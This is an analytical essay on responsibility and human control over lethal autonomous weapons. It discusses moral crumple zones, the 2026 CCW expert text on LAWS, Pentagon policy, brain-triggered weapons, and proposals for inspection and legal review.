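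Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then had about four minutes to recover, and failed. Airbus knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that the autopilot met its certification standard as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over. Under that standard, therefore, only the pilots could be counted as having failed.

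In 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

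Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States, not who is legally liable. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A *New York Times* headline blamed a computer mistake. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. People in a crumple zone are not always innocent. The Uber driver had been looking at her phone when she was supposed to be watching the road. She deserved some of the blame, but that doesn't explain why she was the only one convicted.

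In the lorry case, a finding of operator error would suit everyone involved except the operator. Filler warns that senior leaders can say they lacked knowledge or control, which shifts accountability down the ranks and weakens it at the top. He calls the effect a "moral car wash" because technical procedures make a decision to kill look authorised without anyone feeling that they made it.

Augmentation makes the problem harder. Suppose the operator also wore a device that stimulated her brain to reduce hesitation. Filler worries that suppressing fear, hesitation or remorse could damage the faculties that responsibility depends on. If the army insists that she was in control, she may be blamed for a lack of hesitation that the army caused. The pilots' lawyers made roughly this argument about stimulants after the Tarnak Farm bombing. But if the army says she was not in control, others are likely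 to use the same excuse. The commander can blame the device, its manufacturer can blame the commander who ordered her to wear it, and the ministry can blame the assemblage.

### Causing, controlling, being blameworthy and being liable

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if we split the question "who was responsible?" into four. A person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something she did. She controls it if she can determine, for reasons she understands, whether it happens. She is blameworthy if she did something wrong and has no adequate excuse. She is liable if others may make her pay, resign or accept another penalty, and the rules can make her liable even when she is not to blame.

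| | Caused the deaths? | Controlled what? | To blame for what? | Liable how? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Yes | The quality of the labels | Careless labelling, more so if it knew the purpose | Possibly to the army, under its contract |
| Developer | Yes | The design and the warning | Burying the warning | Her company possibly, under its contract |
| Commander | Yes | The place, the season and the pace | Using software he didn't understand, in a hurry | Could lose his command |
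| Operator | Yes | Whether this missile flew, though she knew little about the target | Little, unless she ignored something visible | Could face discipline |

Several people can cause the same harm without reducing each other's part in it. When an investigator adds the supplier to the list of causes, the operator is still as much a cause as before. The claim that agency is distributed is most convincing when it is about causation.

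Liability to pay can be shared too. If the relatives are owed 400,000 dollars, it makes no difference to them whether one party pays it all or four pay 100,000 each, as long as everybody pays. The state can also pay the whole sum. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Control is easier to lose when it is shared. In the lorry case, the developer had the knowledge and the operator had the veto, so nobody had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition guards against a similar problem. Sharing gives a missile's potential victims more protection if two people each understand the target and can each stop the missile.

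The commander is no less to blame for his haste because the supplier was also careless, so naming several people need not excuse any of them. However, blame can't be moved to someone who did nothing wrong, and four small faults don't add up to one grave fault that a court could attribute to somebody. Even if the supplier had been careful, the commander had read the manual and the operator had taken five minutes, the same four people might still have died because of an error nobody could have foreseen. Their relatives could then receive compensation and a full explanation, but it would be wrong to blame anyone for the deaths.

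## What should rules on human control require?

Diplomats have spent more than a decade on rules that would apply before a strike, unlike blame and compensation, which come after it. In 2026 they agreed on a text about human control, but not on whether it should be binding.

### The law at the end of 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026. According to the Turkish news channel Anews, it gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In 2028 the experts are due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

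The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee that October. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

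The law of war already applies to these weapons. What states dispute is how much it requires of the people who use them, and the experts' own text is the best guide to how far they agree. The experts adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, after working for more than two years from a draft that their chair kept revising. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, contains the sentence that most of the later argument was about. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", it begins, "to ensure the use and effects of LAWS are in compliance with international law". The word "meaningful" doesn't appear in the draft. States should ensure this judgement and control through measures that include the following:

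- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- No significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself.

In the last week of talks, the phrase became "control and human judgment". According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said the order mattered because "human judgment and control", presented as a single concept, might suggest that somebody has to control the weapon continuously while it operates. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. Greece accepted the change because the text still made clear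 that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to controlling weapons "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the phrase as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

The change is easier to defend than it looks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants strict rules, told the same meeting that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene in each shot. A commander can still decide when and in which sector to switch such a system on, and for how long.

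People can only control effects that somebody can foresee, but the text became weaker on this point. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the chair had deleted a demand for effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". It also pointed out that the draft gave states duties to maintain human control without clearly prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it. In September the chair removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the treaty word "shall", while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

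### The American standard

The US Department of Defense set its current standard in a 2023 directive, which requires designers of autonomous weapons to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't mention control, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide which level is appropriate. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to take account of advances in AI, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon's 90-day deadline fell in September, so the 2023 phrase may no longer reflect what American operators will have to do in future.

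The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In a fuller version of the report, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing present systems, but the word "critical" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

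The American military is organising itself around autonomous weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

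### Does a brain response count as intervention?

The December draft describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". The word "functionally" was added after Article 36's *A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025) warned that "integrated combination" might seem to cover only weapons contained in one physical unit. With the addition, a camera, a computer and a gun in three different places can more easily count as one system.

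The definition applies less clearly to Koecke's Mode B, in which a gun fires whenever a soldier's brain responds to a picture of a target. If anything the soldier's body contributes counts as an intervention, the weapon falls outside the definition, because the soldier's brain identifies the target. If an intervention has to be deliberate, the soldier doesn't intervene, and the weapon may fall inside the definition. Even then, a lawyer could object that the brain isn't a technological component and that the remaining components can't identify a target without it.

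The chair's last explanation, given hours before the adoption, answers part of this. He said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what it was designed for. It would therefore cover a gun that also has ordinary detection software and could fire at targets with the electrode cap unplugged, even while a soldier is wearing the cap. It's still unclear whether the definition covers a gun that can't find targets without a brain. The chair also said a weapon remains within the definition if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks among them. The soldier in Mode B has likewise chosen only a category, such as armed attackers, so his earlier choice wouldn't take the gun outside the definition. But the explanation leaves open whether his brain is part of the system or the human who intervenes in it.

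An earlier draft, from July 2024, would have helped because it extended the definition to weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed that sentence as protection against loopholes, but the December 2025 draft omits it. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with fellow campaigners Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, described autonomous weapons as selecting targets by "sensor processing rather than human input". This wording has a similar gap, because an electrode cap is a sensor that processes human input. The Pentagon has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and a manufacturer could argue that the soldier's brain had selected them.

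Suppose an official inspects Mode B with a checklist. A trained operator is present and awake, and he can disconnect himself. The log shows a response from his brain before every shot, which is better evidence of human participation than would be available for most weapons. The official ticks every box, although the operator never decided to shoot the goatherd. An officer who approves a name on a target list after 20 seconds would also pass such a checklist. Because he approves the name, the software that made the list isn't a LAWS, so the measures against automation bias in the December draft don't apply to it.

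The gap would matter more if states banned autonomous weapons that target people directly, as the ICRC (2026) proposed to the experts. An army could then try to avoid the ban by making a human brain part of the system. Even if it succeeded, it would still have to obey the general law of war, under which Koecke considers Mode B unlawful.

One fix would be to count an intervention only if the operator could have recognised a reason against the particular attack and stopped it in time. Mode B fails that test, and so does an operator whose refusals reach the weapon too late. A soldier's reflex shot with a rifle still wouldn't count as an autonomous attack, because a rifle doesn't identify or select targets.

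### Four proposals and what an inspector could check

Better wording would still leave a line between autonomous weapons and everything else. Emily Jones wants to regulate the whole range of technologies from the enhanced human to the autonomous machine. An army then gains nothing by moving a weapon from one category to another. (Johns's reply, that existing law already sustains the arms makers, is a reason to change that law too.)

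To apply Jones's idea, an inspector could list the steps in one kind of attack, such as noticing, identifying, choosing and holding fire. For each step, she could ask which drug, device or program affects it, then test soldiers with and without the equipment. If soldiers who wear a gunfire locator shoot at friendly patrols more often than soldiers without one, the locator has changed who gets shot, whatever category it belongs to. The difficulty is that spectacles and coffee are on the same range as this equipment, so a workable rule would need a threshold, such as covering only equipment that measurably changes which people soldiers attack or how often they hold back.

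Ingvild Bode, who studied the air-defence accidents with Watts, focuses on what happens to the people involved. *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026), written as notes for a UN meeting that June, defines human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". Control is nominal when people appear to perform important legal or ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Bode's best example is decision-support software, which leaves the final say over targets to a person. The experts' definition does not cover this software.

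Bode recommends two practices developed with practitioners and others in a European research project. Operators should be able to check a system's output against other sources, challenge it, and report problems to people who worked on earlier stages. Armies should also keep records that pass on knowledge, concerns and risks along the chain of command. An inspector could ask for the last 50 challenges and find out who answered them, how long it took and whether anybody changed the software. She could also trace how far a warning went. In the lorry case, she would discover that the developer's finding about farmland went no further than an appendix.

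A complaints channel is of little use to an operator who has only 15 seconds, so the inspector would also have to measure how much time operators have. If operators never challenge anything, the software may be excellent, or they may be afraid to complain. Bode acknowledges that the practice depends on an organisation's openness. For Mode B, the channel might lead to later improvements in the weapon, but operators couldn't use it to stop a shot as it happens.

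Lucy Suchman's 2025 proposal reaches furthest beyond the operator, extending meaningful human control to democratic governance. American policy shows why this might be desirable. The April targeting doctrine isn't classified, but the Pentagon approved it without telling the public, who can now read only the 2018 edition. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. The dispute over this limit, which a legislature could have set, ended up in court.

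An inspector who took democratic control seriously would probably work for a parliament. She could check whether its members had seen the error rates, the display threshold and the time allowed per target before they paid for a system, and whether the army told them about later changes. Members who know all this can still approve a bad weapon. Williams's complaint also applies, because the people under the drones usually have no vote in the country that sends them.

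Legal review of neurotechnology as a means of warfare is the narrowest proposal and the closest to existing law. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review a gun fired by brain signals, whether or not it is a LAWS. Under the December draft, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how a LAWS identifies, selects or attacks targets. If the same rule were applied to brain interfaces, new decoding software, or perhaps a new user, would be a reason to test again.

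Mantellassi and Madziwa's primer for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests questions for such a review, including whether an attacker could feed the interface false signals and how much of the judgement is still the soldier's. UNIDIR has also prepared a field manual with realistic scenarios and legal questions about autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air (UNODA, 2026). A state could run similar scenarios with soldiers wearing an interface. An inspector would want each soldier's error rate when rested and when exhausted, the delay between brain response and shot, the time the soldier needs to cancel, and the results of attempts to deceive the device. Individual figures matter because a group with an average error rate of 5 per cent could include a soldier whose rate rises to 20 per cent after a night without sleep.

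Weapons reviews are weak because each state conducts its own and rarely has to show anyone the result. Under the December draft, states are encouraged, but not required, to exchange practices. The Protocol's review article doesn't bind states outside the Protocol, including the United States and Türkiye. Türkiye said in September that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

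The proposals also differ in which cases they reach.

| Rule or proposal | Gun fired by a brain response | Target list approved in 20 seconds | Stimulants for pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the December draft | Doubtful | No | No |
| Jones: the whole range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bode: agency at every stage | Yes, if the decoding software counts as AI | Yes | No |
| Suchman: democratic government | If legislators can get the records | If legislators can get the records | If legislators can get the records |
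| Legal review of means of warfare | Yes | Only if the software counts as a means or method of warfare | Probably not |

Legal review seems best for a brain-controlled gun, because it can stop the weapon before anybody uses it. It helps much less with target lists, because the same software can be harmless or deadly depending on whether the office using it is careful or hurried. Bode's records and challenges suit target lists better, since they still apply once the software is in use. Jones's proposal is most useful for deciding what should be regulated at all, and the rules themselves could then differ.

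### Does wider control excuse the commander?

All these proposals give more people a part in control, so it is reasonable to fear that the person who orders an attack will do less. If reviewers, developers and a parliamentary committee have approved the software, a commander may assume that it is safe to use in the attack at hand. The British delegate rightly argued that a narrow focus on one stage of a weapon's life would miss important forms of governance, but a rule that covers every stage without saying who is responsible would make it easier for a ministry to avoid blame.

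Existing law offers a way to avoid this problem. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A developer's duty to report errors doesn't replace this duty, and either person can breach their own duty even if the other doesn't. States could say so explicitly, and add that missing information is a reason not to attack. In the lorry case, the commander would then have to read the test results for farmland before using the software there. If the developer had hidden them, she would breach her duty, and the commander would still breach his if he used the software without them.

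Before an operation, an inspector could check the commander's part by asking what the system will attack in that location, in which conditions it goes wrong, and what would make the commander call off the operation. She could then compare the answers with the test file. An air-defence commander could answer these questions before switching the system to automatic, so the rule wouldn't require a decision every few seconds.

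The commander also needs the authority to refuse. If his superiors replace officers who won't use the software, his signature will show only that a human was present, as the brain response does in the log of Mode B.
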